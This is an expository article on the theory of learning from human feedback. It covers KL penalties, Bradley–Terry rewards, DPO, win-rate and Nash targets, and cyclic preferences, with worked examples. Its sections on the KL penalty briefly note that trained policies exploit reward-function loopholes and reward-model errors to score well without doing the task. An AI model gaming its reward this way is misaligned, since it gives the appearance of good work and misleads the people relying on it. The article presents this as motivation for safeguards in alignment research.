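# Pairwise preference and Nash targets in KL-regularised learning from human feedback

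## Preference data, policies and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for tuning a language model on people's judgements of its output. In the most common version, a person reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one, and developers adjust the model so that it writes more of what people pick. A penalty keeps the tuned model close to the original. Most developers turn the judgements into a single score, or reward, for each response and train the model to score well. In a second approach, developers keep the judgements in pairs. They use the probability that people prefer one response to another, and look for a model whose responses win such comparisons as often as possible, or for one that no other model beats. The two approaches can favour different responses even when they use the same judgements.

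*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. In conventional reinforcement learning, a designer must write a reward function in advance, which is very hard for a task like answering questions well. Learning systems also exploit loopholes in a badly written function and collect reward without doing the task. Human comparisons avoid some of these problems and require less skill than demonstrations, since a judge can recognise the better of two poems without being able to write either.

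### Prompts, policies and labelled pairs

A prompt, x, is the text a user gives the model, and a response, y, is the text the model returns. Language models write in tokens (words or pieces of words), drawing each one at random from a distribution that depends on the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so for a given prompt the model defines a probability distribution over responses. Researchers call this distribution a policy, and write π(y | x) for the probability that policy π answers prompt x with response y.

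The KL penalty grows as the tuned policy moves away from a fixed model called the reference policy, π_ref. The reference policy is usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, which means training on example answers, and tuning usually starts from the same model.

A labelled pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which response a judge preferred. The winner is usually written y_w and the loser y_l. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, and had them rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

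### The preference probability

Judges do not always agree, so the natural quantity to attach to a pair is a probability. P(y ≻ y′ | x) is the chance that a randomly drawn judge prefers y to y′ as a response to x. The two directions sum to one:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = 1 − P(y′ ≻ y | x).

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) calls this property antisymmetry. A response compared with itself therefore scores exactly 1/2. For the property to hold when there are ties, they must be scored by a convention, such as counting each tie as half a win for each response.

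Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, treat each judge's verdict on a pair as fixed, so all the randomness comes from the choice of judge. Judges often disagree; Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual labels in two public datasets. Setting aside pairs on which everybody reported a tie or a slight preference, they found that annotators diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, though the figures are not quite comparable because HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response separately. They attribute most of the disagreement to matters like length, format and vague prompts, and a smaller part to outright errors in the responses. For example, one prompt asked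 whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Neither response was a mistake, but one spent 356 words on factors to consider, while the other took 53 words and left it to personal taste.

The other source of randomness is inconsistency in a single judge's answers. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to judge the same pairs again with their earlier answers hidden. They chose the same side in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, and the misses include ties on the second occasion as well as reversals. For scale, someone who picked a given side with probability 0.8 on each occasion, independently, would match their own earlier answer 68% of the time.

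Both kinds of randomness enter P in the same way. A value of 0.7 could mean that seven judges in ten always pick y, or that every judge picks y seven times in ten, and an objective built on P alone takes the same value in both cases. It is debatable whether it should. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that somebody who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts can have a weak preference worth training on. They object to treating such choices as a preference when the judge has none, or when the choice depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of presentation. No formula for combining preferences fixes this problem, and the mathematics below takes P as given.

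### The KL penalty

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. For the tuned policy and the reference policy, at a fixed prompt, it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

This is the average, over responses that the tuned policy writes, of the log of how much likelier each has become. Suppose only two responses to the necklace question exist, the long one and the short one, and the reference policy writes each half the time. A tuned policy that writes the short one 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), which is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. If it always writes the short one, the divergence is log 2, about 0.69. The KL penalty is τ times the divergence, where τ is a positive number that the developer chooses, and a larger τ keeps the two policies closer. (Many papers write β for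 this τ.)

As *ARMOR* (2026) notes, this direction of KL penalises responses that are unlikely under the reference policy but does not penalise the loss of valid ones. Suppose the reference policy writes the long response 99% of the time. A policy that always writes the long response has a divergence of only 0.01, even though it never writes the short one, while a policy that always writes the short response has a divergence of 4.6. The penalty is infinite if a policy ever writes a response to which the reference policy gives probability zero.

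In training, implementations estimate the KL penalty from sampled responses instead of summing over all possible ones. The log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so they can compute the estimate token by token, and they usually add the reward at the end, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

The main reason for the KL penalty is that learned scores are reliable only near the data they were learned from. A policy that drifts far enough produces kinds of text that no judge ever compared, and it may find responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give this reason and add that the penalty maintains variety by preventing a collapse onto single high-reward answers. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in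 RLHF* (2026) also lists preserving the reference policy's existing knowledge as a reason.

Experiments without the penalty support the first reason. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model against one reward model and graded it with a second, larger one that was not used in training. It recorded the KL divergence from the starting model but did not penalise it. Under two standard training algorithms, both scores rose at first, then the gap between them widened as the divergence grew. With one of these algorithms, PPO, the held-out score had improved by 1.20 at its peak, while the training score had improved by 2.35. The two reward models may not share a scale, so the widening of the gap is better evidence than its size at any one point. The held-out score is also only a model's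 estimate of human preference.

Variety is a weaker reason for using the KL penalty. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) argues that a policy can satisfy the penalised objective while concentrating its probability on a narrow set of high-reward responses, as one would expect from the lopsidedness described above.

### The best policy under the penalty

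One short result underlies most of the theory. Fix a prompt, and let f(y) be any finite number attached to each response: a reward, say, or an average chance of winning. The only requirement is that f stays fixed while π varies. The problem is to choose π so as to maximise

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) f(y) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The solution is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(f(y)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(f(y)/τ).

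Z only makes the probabilities sum to one, so the solution is usually written as π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(f(y)/τ). The optimal policy is the reference policy tilted exponentially towards responses with high f.

Azar and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues both give the proof, which takes a few lines. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

f(y) = τ log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + τ log Z.

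Put this in place of f in J. The terms in π_ref cancel, and what remains is

J(π) = τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. So J reaches its maximum only at π = π*.

The last formula also shows that any other policy π falls short of the optimum by exactly τ KL(π ‖ π*). Maximising the penalised objective is therefore equivalent to minimising KL(π ‖ π*). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) builds on this equivalence, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence that updates it. Training may not reach π*, because a real network can represent only some distributions and training stops at some point.

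For any two responses Z drops out of the ratio:

π*(y) / π*(y′) = ( π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′) ) · exp( (f(y) − f(y′)) / τ ).

Only differences in f matter, so adding the same constant to f for every response does not change the optimal policy. Azar and colleagues work through a case with two responses, a reference policy that picks each equally often, and f equal to 0.75 for one response and 0.25 for the other. The optimal policy gives the better response probability σ(0.5/τ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. This probability is 0.51 at τ = 10, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1. If the reference policy instead produces the better response only one time in ten, the optimal policy favours it only when τ is below about 0.23.

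As τ goes to infinity, f(y)/τ goes to zero for every response and π* approaches π_ref. As τ goes to zero, π* concentrates on the response with the highest f among those with nonzero probability under π_ref. If several responses tie, they share the probability in proportion to their probabilities under π_ref.

### The standard practice

The Bradley–Terry model is the usual bridge from comparisons to scores. It assumes that each response has a scalar reward r(x, y) and that

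P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ).

Equivalently, the difference between two rewards is the log-odds of the preference, log(P/(1 − P)). A preference of 70% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.85. The assumption is strong because one number per response cannot represent every pattern of pairwise preference.

Standard RLHF has two stages after the comparisons are collected. The first fits a reward model to the labelled pairs by minimising the average of −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), which pushes winners' rewards above losers'. The second tunes the policy to maximise expected reward minus the KL penalty, usually with PPO. This stage's target is the tilted policy above with f = r.

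Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues read the rearranged formula for f the other way round, so that any policy π implies a reward τ log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), up to a constant that cancels when two responses to one prompt are compared. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves a loss in the policy alone, the average over labelled pairs of

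−log σ( τ log( π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x) ) − τ log( π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x) ) ).

Azar and colleagues proved that DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same optimal policy when given the same comparison data, provided a best-fitting reward exists. This holds even if the preferences do not obey the Bradley–Terry model. DPO is easier to run, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it as a standard alternative for open-weight models.

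### Three separate choices

The standard recipe settles several questions at once. Azar and colleagues pull them apart with a more general objective:

maximise E[ Ψ( P(y ≻ y′ | x) ) ] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π and y′ drawn from μ.

Here Ψ is any non-decreasing function, and μ is the comparison distribution, from which we draw the responses y′ compared with y. When μ is fixed, averaging Ψ(P(y ≻ y′ | x)) over y′ gives each y a number f(y), and the exponential formula applies directly.

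Ψ determines which function of the preferences to maximise. If Ψ leaves P unchanged, a rise from 50% to 60% counts as much as one from 89% to 99%, but if it converts P to log-odds, the second rise counts more than five times as much as the first.

The policy μ supplies the responses that a given response is compared against. It can be the policy that generated the training pairs or the reference policy, which are often, but not necessarily, the same model. It can also be the policy being trained, or an opponent that adapts to it, as in the search for a Nash equilibrium. In these last two cases, f changes with π, so the proof above is no longer sufficient by itself.

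The last choice is the strength and form of the penalty. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) also treats regularisation as separate from the preference model and the source of the data. KL is one of the f-divergences, which *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) covers in a single analysis. This family also includes KL in the opposite direction, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation distance. The exponential tilt results from the KL penalty in the direction given here, and another divergence would generally turn the same f into a different policy.

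## The average chance of winning as the quantity to maximise

The simplest version of the general objective leaves each preference probability as it is and keeps μ fixed. The number attached to a response is then its average win probability:

P(y ≻ μ | x) = Σ_y′ μ(y′ | x) P(y ≻ y′ | x).

This is the chance that a random judge prefers y to a random response from μ. If μ is last year's model, it is the share of comparisons with last year's model that y would win. Averaging again, over the responses that a policy writes, gives a number for the whole policy:

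P(π ≻ μ | x) = Σ_y π(y | x) P(y ≻ μ | x).

Researchers usually call this the win rate of π against μ.

### The win-rate target

Azar and colleagues average the win rate over prompts as well, and propose to maximise

P(π ≻ μ) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The win-rate target is the policy that does this. Both terms are averages over prompts, so one can solve the problem for each prompt separately and leave x out of the notation. Since μ is fixed, the general solution applies with f(y) = P(y ≻ μ):

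π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( P(y ≻ μ)/τ ).

Average win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which makes values of τ easy to interpret. At τ = 1, the tilt can raise the probability of one response relative to another by a factor of at most e, about 2.7, however strong the preferences are. At τ = 0.1, the limit is e^10, or about 22,000.

The definition uses neither a reward nor a Bradley–Terry model. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) makes this point about win rates against a reference policy, which can be determined from the preference probabilities for the relevant pairs alone. If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from μ, the share of y's comparisons that y wins is an unbiased estimate of P(y ≻ μ). In practice a long response rarely occurs twice, so a developer needs a model that generalises from similar responses. Azar and colleagues observe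 that an estimate of P(y ≻ μ) could serve as the reward in ordinary RLHF. They consider this resource-intensive, and their IPO loss targets the same policy directly from labelled pairs.

The average win probabilities are also well defined when preferences are cyclic. In one of Azar and colleagues' examples, y₁ beats y₂ with probability 0.99, y₂ beats y₃ with probability 0.75, and y₃ beats y₁ with probability 0.75, while y₄ beats each of the others with probability 0.75. No assignment of one reward per response can reproduce this cycle. Under a uniform μ, the averages for y₁ to y₄ are about 0.50, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.69, so y₄ ranks first.

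### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. A beats B with probability 0.55 and C with probability 0.55, and B beats C with probability 0.95. Let μ and the reference policy both be uniform.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win probability | π* at τ = 1 | π* at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.533 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
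| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.633 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

A beats every other response with probability above one half, which makes it a Condorcet winner. But B has the highest average chance of winning, and the win-rate target favours B at every τ.

This happens because averaging counts the size of each win. A's row is higher than B's by 0.05 in the columns for A and B, but B's is higher by 0.40 in the column for C. B's average is therefore higher by (0.40 − 0.05 − 0.05)/3 = 0.10. B's near-certain win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A whenever C makes up more than a ninth of the comparison responses.

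Choosing a different fixed μ does not solve this problem in general. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any μ chosen in advance, there are preferences under which the win-rate target fails to put a Condorcet winner first.

Putting B first is not obviously a mistake. If somebody will actually compare the model's answer with a random draw from μ, B is the better choice, with a 63% chance of winning compared with 53% for A. A is better for a developer who wants an answer that no particular alternative beats. The two aims favour different answers because A beats each alternative only narrowly, with 45% of judges preferring B to A and 45% preferring C to A.

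The policy moves further towards B as the penalty weight τ falls. At τ = 1 it has a win rate of 0.515 against μ and a KL divergence below 0.01 from the reference policy. At τ = 0.1 the win rate is 0.597 and the divergence is 0.38. A policy that always wrote B would have a win rate of 0.633, the highest possible here, and a divergence of log 3, or about 1.10. This maximum is well below 1 partly because a third of the comparisons are with B itself.

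Each of these policies has the highest win rate possible at its divergence, because a policy with the same divergence and a higher win rate would also score higher on the penalised objective, which π* maximises. As *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) notes, researchers customarily compare alignment methods by their win rate at a given divergence from the reference policy. When μ is the reference policy, varying τ in the win-rate target therefore traces the best curve of win rate against divergence that any method could reach.

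### Why the averages always come to one half

The three averages in the example, 0.533, 0.633 and 0.333, have a mean of exactly 0.5. Something similar holds for any preferences and any μ, provided the averages are weighted by μ:

Σ_y μ(y) P(y ≻ μ) = Σ_y Σ_y′ μ(y) μ(y′) P(y ≻ y′) = 1/2.

A policy μ's win rate against itself is always 1/2. This win rate is the sum of μ(y) μ(y′) P(y ≻ y′) over all pairs (y, y′), and swapping the names y and y′ does not change its value. When the original and swapped sums are added, each pair contributes μ(y) μ(y′) [P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y)]. The two probabilities in brackets add to 1, so each pair contributes μ(y) μ(y′) and the total is 1. Since the two sums are equal, each is 1/2.

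An average win probability is therefore relative. Suppose all three responses contained the same factual error, and somebody corrected it in each of them. If judges' comparisons came out as before, the averages and the target policy would not change. A response's average can also fall when the response has not changed. The 2026 paper *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* shows that when a developer trains one model specifically for a benchmark, a rival's win rate on the leaderboard can drop while the rival's own score stays the same.

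A model's share of wins can stay level while voters reject both answers more often. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people compare answers from two anonymous models and can pick a winner, call a tie, or vote that both answers are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million of these votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change over the period. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, on a mean of 17.1%. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes had no trend.

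In this case the voters had changed rather than the models, and the authors think that better models elsewhere had raised people's standards. Choosing the better of two answers does not depend on those standards, which helps a developer who wants labels from different years to mean the same thing but is a drawback for one who needs to know whether either answer is good enough to give to a user.

A win rate can still measure progress if the opponent stays the same. By the same source's estimate, an average model on the site in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against an average model from May 2023. The share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site had barely changed, from 19.4% to 20.6%.

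### Zhang and Ranganath's argument for win rates

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that a form of win rate is the only evaluation that respects both the preferences and the prevalences in the data. This would rule out many other ways to summarise pairwise preferences, such as by a response's worst result or by the number of rivals it beats. Their starting point is a judge who picks one of two responses to a prompt, which is how preference data arise. They then ask what score V(π, μ) to give a policy π relative to an anchor μ, the policy that supplies its opponents.

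Preference-consistency constrains the score when nothing is random except the judge. Suppose that π always writes y and the anchor always writes y′. The premise requires that V be higher whenever P(y ≻ y′) is higher, so that nothing else about the two responses matters. It follows that

V = h( P(y ≻ y′) )

for some strictly increasing function h.

Prevalence-consistency requires each response to count in proportion to how often the policy writes it. If a policy writes A 30% of the time and B 70% of the time, its score against a given anchor is 0.3 times A's score plus 0.7 times B's. The anchor's responses and the prompts are also weighted by how often they occur. V is therefore bilinear, meaning it is linear in the policy and linear in the anchor.

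Together the premises leave very little room. The values of a bilinear function on single outcomes determine it completely, a fact that *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015) also uses, in a study of voting rules that choose by lottery. Preference-consistency supplies those values, up to the choice of h. The score of any policy against any anchor must therefore be

V(π, μ) = Σ_y Σ_y′ π(y) μ(y′) h( P(y ≻ y′) ),

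averaged over prompts. If h leaves probabilities unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate.

Because h is applied to each pairwise probability before averaging, it can change which of two policies scores higher. Squaring each probability can do this, for example, although squaring the final win rate cannot. "Win rate up to an increasing transformation" therefore covers criteria that can rank the same policies differently.

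The proof is short and I think few people would dispute it, so everything depends on whether one accepts the premises.

### Testing the premises

Linearity in the anchor rules out worst-case criteria. In the three-response example, the lowest entry in A's row is 0.50, compared with 0.45 for B and 0.05 for C, so a worst-case criterion picks A. Such a criterion violates prevalence-consistency, under which a rival that is rare in the anchor has little effect on a response's score, however often it beats that response. This seems right when the anchor represents the alternatives people have. It is harder to defend when the anchor μ is just the model that generated the training pairs.

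Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, describe the usual alternative, a game in which the opponent adapts. They note that its equilibrium policies may be more robust and less specific to the distribution that generated the data. Against any one fixed opponent, a player in this game faces the same optimisation problem as under the win-rate target. Someone who wants a policy to do well against the worst-case opponent can therefore accept win rate as the score for a single contest and object only to choosing one fixed opponent.

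A rival set of axioms leads to the same result. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) relies on a theorem by Brandl and Brandt about combining many people's preferences over lotteries, which here are probability distributions over responses. Given some conditions on the individual preferences, only one method of combining them treats everybody alike, respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant alternatives. This method ranks a maximal lottery highest, which is a distribution that no other distribution beats more than half the time. In the example, the maximal lottery always produces A.

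The two theorems reach different conclusions about preferences of the same form. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) represents a preference between lotteries p and q by a bilinear function φ with φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p), and a win rate minus one half has this form. Zhang and Ranganath fix q and rank each policy p by its win rate against q, whereas a maximal lottery p must satisfy φ(p, q) ≥ 0 for every q. This difference accounts for the disagreement over A and B.

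The win rate is linear in the policy, so it places no value on variety. Suppose that half of all people want the long answer to the necklace question and half want the short one. Every policy has a win rate of one half, whether it always writes the long answer, always writes the short one or mixes them. But if a user can ask for a second answer, a policy that picks at random each time has a three in four chance of giving the preferred kind at least once, while a policy that never varies has only a one in two chance. No score that is linear in the policy can reward this, because the benefit depends on both answers together.

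For the same reason, without a penalty, at least one best policy writes just one response. Any variety in the win-rate target comes from ties and the KL penalty, and the penalty may not preserve much. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings specify a target concentrated on one kind of response, so collapse can happen even when training works perfectly. One cause is the exponential tilt. With τ at 0.001, the gap of 0.10 between B and A would make B e^100 times as likely as A.

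Equal rewards cause a different problem, because tied responses keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy, whatever the value of τ. GX-Chen and colleagues address this by raising the reward of good responses that the reference policy rarely writes. In their experiments, this increased variety without loss of quality, both in language models and in models that design molecules. The reward then depends on the reference policy as well as on people's preferences, so the objective is no longer pure win rate. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also attributes the problem to the objective, and considers weak regularisation and poor exploration an incomplete explanation.

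Preference-consistency also ignores how much a preference matters. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Both preference probabilities are close to 1, so both improvements get nearly the same score. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, illustrate the consequence with three prompts. One model is better by 0.2 units on each of two prompts, and the other is better by 100 units on a medical prompt. A win-rate comparison favours the first model, which wins two prompts out of three. They prove that no algorithm given only which response won can always find the most preferred model among those available.

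Training makes trade-offs of this kind. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that 27% had a higher loss at the end than at the start, although the overall loss fell. As a remedy, they asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, and collected over 25,000 such judgements. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on which response won. The first model had the advantage of being tested on the same kind of label it was trained on, so the result is good evidence that the amounts contain information but weaker evidence that they measure importance.

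Their proposal still maximises an average, so it is compatible with linearity. It also needs data that pairwise verdicts do not contain. Zhang and Ranganath's theorem can be accepted as a result about how to use pairwise verdicts, but it gives no reason to collect only those.

### What the theorem leaves open

Someone who accepts both premises must still choose h and the anchor, and in the three-response example those choices decide between A and B. With h as the identity and a uniform anchor, B comes first. A steep S-shaped h, which counts a win probability of 0.55 almost as much as one of 0.95, puts A first, and so does an anchor that gives C low probability. The theorem excludes C, because A does better than C against every possible opponent, but it does not resolve the only hard question in this example, which is whether A or B should come first.

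The anchor also matters when developers use win rates to rank finished models. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) ranked 22 models on 750 prompts by their win rates against a single anchor, using each model as the anchor in turn, and compared each ranking with one based on all possible pairings. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rank correlation was 0.957 when the anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-strength model, and 0.818 when it was o3, the strongest. On about 500 prompts o3 beat every other model, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compared. Part of the effect is therefore lost statistical power, which more prompts could restore, rather than a difference in what the win rates measure.

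The theorem does not cover the KL penalty. The divergence is not linear in π, so the penalised objective is not an evaluation of the kind the theorem permits. Zhang and Ranganath's premises support measuring win rate, but the reasons for staying near the reference policy are separate.

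## What a scalar reward assumes, and what it learns when the assumption fails

The win-rate target uses preference probabilities directly. Standard RLHF and DPO summarise them with one reward per response, which preserves all the information only when the probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model. When they do not, fitting still returns a reward, but it is less obvious what that reward measures.

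### What one number per response requires

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that one response beats another are the difference between their rewards. Since r(y₁) − r(y₃) = [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] + [r(y₂) − r(y₃)], the log-odds add, which means the odds multiply. If y₁ beats y₂ 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1) and y₂ beats y₃ 70% of the time (about 2.33 to 1), then y₁ must beat y₃ with odds of 3.5 to 1, or about 78% of the time.

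*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a test for whether a reward can reproduce every preference probability, provided none is 0 or 1. Such a reward exists if and only if, for every sequence of responses that returns to its starting point, the log-odds that each response is preferred to the one before it sum to zero.

Few sets of preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the practical question is how badly it fails. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, n responses have n(n−1)/2 separate preference probabilities, but n rewards supply only n − 1 independent differences. Ten responses have 45 probabilities but only 9 independent differences.

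One weaker condition keeps the scores but allows increasing curves other than the logistic function. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) calls this linear stochastic transitivity. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, for example, uses the cumulative normal curve. If A is preferred to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, this model predicts that A is preferred to C 78.2% of the time. The logistic function gives 77.8%, so the choice of curve makes little difference here.

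Strong transitivity requires no scores, only an ordering in which, whenever y₁ ranks above y₂ and y₂ ranks above y₃, y₁ beats y₃ at least as often as y₁ beats y₂ and at least as often as y₂ beats y₃. Plain transitivity, which statisticians call weak stochastic transitivity, requires only that if y₁ beats y₂ at least half the time and y₂ beats y₃ at least half the time, then y₁ beats y₃ at least half the time. The Bradley–Terry model implies strong transitivity because the sum of two non-negative reward gaps is at least as large as either gap. Strong transitivity in turn implies plain transitivity.

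In the three-response example, A beats each of B and C with probability 0.55, and B beats C with probability 0.95. The table gives the value each condition would require for the chain above and for A against C.

| Condition | After 0.60 and 0.70 | A against C | Does the actual 0.55 satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | exactly 0.78 | exactly 0.96 | No |
| Strong transitivity | at least 0.70 | at least 0.95 | No |
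| Transitivity | at least 0.50 | at least 0.50 | Yes |

The example has a consistent majority ranking, A then B then C, but no reward can represent its preference probabilities. A reward would make the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to zero, and here they sum to 0.20 + 2.94 − 0.20 = 2.94.

Preferences like these can arise naturally. Suppose that C is the same answer as B with a spelling mistake added, and that A is a different answer. Almost everybody prefers B to C, because nothing else distinguishes them. The choice between A and B is a matter of taste, and hardly anybody would choose differently if C replaced B. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this, because a large gap between B and C must also show up when each is compared with A.

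Xing obtains the same pattern from judges who all share one true ranking. In that model, the log-odds of a choice are the true difference in value multiplied by the attention the comparison receives, plus any bias. Suppose A, B and C have true values 2, 1 and 0. If judges easily see what separates B from C but struggle to see what is better about A, the log-odds for B over C can be five times those for A over B or A over C. The majority still favours the better response in every pair, but the fitted reward is higher for B than for A.

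On this second account, A is the best response, and its margins are narrow because its merits are hard to check. On the spelling account, the narrow margins reflect differences of taste. Xing proves that choice probabilities alone cannot separate value, attention and bias, so more labels of the same kind would not settle which account is right.

### Cycles from consistent judges

Some preferences violate even plain transitivity, and this can happen even when every individual is consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example with three judges, each equally likely to be asked. The first ranks the responses y₃, y₁, y₂ from best to worst, the second y₂, y₃, y₁, and the third y₁, y₂, y₃. Two of the three judges prefer y₁ to y₂ (the first and third), two prefer y₂ to y₃ (the second and third), and two prefer y₃ to y₁ (the first and second). Each of these preferences therefore has probability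 2/3, and the majority preference is cyclic.

Cycles can also arise within a single system. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) considers language models whose repeated choices form cycles, and argues that the cycles can come from a mixture of several consistent orderings, with the language model following different ones on different occasions. The paper's mixture model recovers the separate orderings from the combined choices. If this is right, the cycles are partly a result of pooling choices made under different orderings.

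*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, with at least three labellers, the probability of a majority cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This holds if every ranking is equally likely, and also under the Luce model of how people rank responses, which allows some responses to be more popular than others.

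This result is weaker evidence against scalar rewards than it looks. If every ranking is equally likely, the population splits evenly on every pair, so a constant reward represents its preferences exactly. The cycles come from sampling noise in a finite panel. The same is largely true of the Luce model, whose pairwise probabilities are Bradley–Terry probabilities and can therefore be represented by a scalar reward. The theorem also covers cycles anywhere among the responses, including cycles among poor responses that should have low probability under any sensible target.

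### When winners and losers are independent

A different way to ask whether a reward exists is to look at how the labelled pairs came about. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a condition under which the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the winning response comes from a distribution p₊ and the losing response comes independently from a distribution p₋. Pairs in which y beats y′ then occur in proportion to p₊(y) p₋(y′), and pairs in which y′ beats y in proportion to p₊(y′) p₋(y). The odds that y beats y′ are the ratio of these:

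[ p₊(y)/p₋(y) ] / [ p₊(y′)/p₋(y′) ].

This is a Bradley–Terry model with reward r(y) = log( p₊(y)/p₋(y) ).

A developer can create such data on purpose by taking every winner from a strong model and every loser from a weak one. The reward then measures how much more likely a response is to come from the strong model than from the weak one. This may not match what people would have chosen, since nobody compared the responses.

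Conversely, if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, some independent way of generating winners and losers would give the same preference probabilities, but the winners and losers in the actual dataset need not be independent. Suppose there are only two responses, every pair contains both, and one is preferred 75% of the time. A reward gap of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 represents this preference exactly, but the winner and loser are completely dependent because the winner determines the loser.

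Dependence between winners and losers is therefore not enough to show that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong dependence as a warning, for example when somebody produces the winners in a dataset by editing the losers. The warning seems sensible in that case because editing creates pairs like an answer with and without a spelling mistake. The preference between the two is very lopsided, but the spelling mistake has no bearing on how either version would fare against a different answer.

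### Evidence on violations

In the best-known experiment on cycles in individual choices, *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky offered people pairs of gambles from a series in which each gamble had a slightly smaller prize and a slightly higher chance of winning than the one before. Participants tended to choose the larger prize when the two gambles were neighbours in the series, but many chose the better chance when the gambles came from opposite ends, which completed a cycle. Tversky had picked participants who showed signs of this in a preliminary session, so the experiment is evidence that people can have cyclic preferences but little evidence of how common such preferences are.

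Xing measured cyclic preferences in human judgements of language models, starting with 57,477 Chatbot Arena comparisons between 64 models. Dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes, covering 32 models and 74 pairs. The analysis splits the variation in the log-odds into a part that some reward could represent and a cyclic part that none could. The cyclic part was 4.2% of the total. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, sampling noise alone would have produced 2.5% on average, and data simulated from that model reached the observed level less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008).

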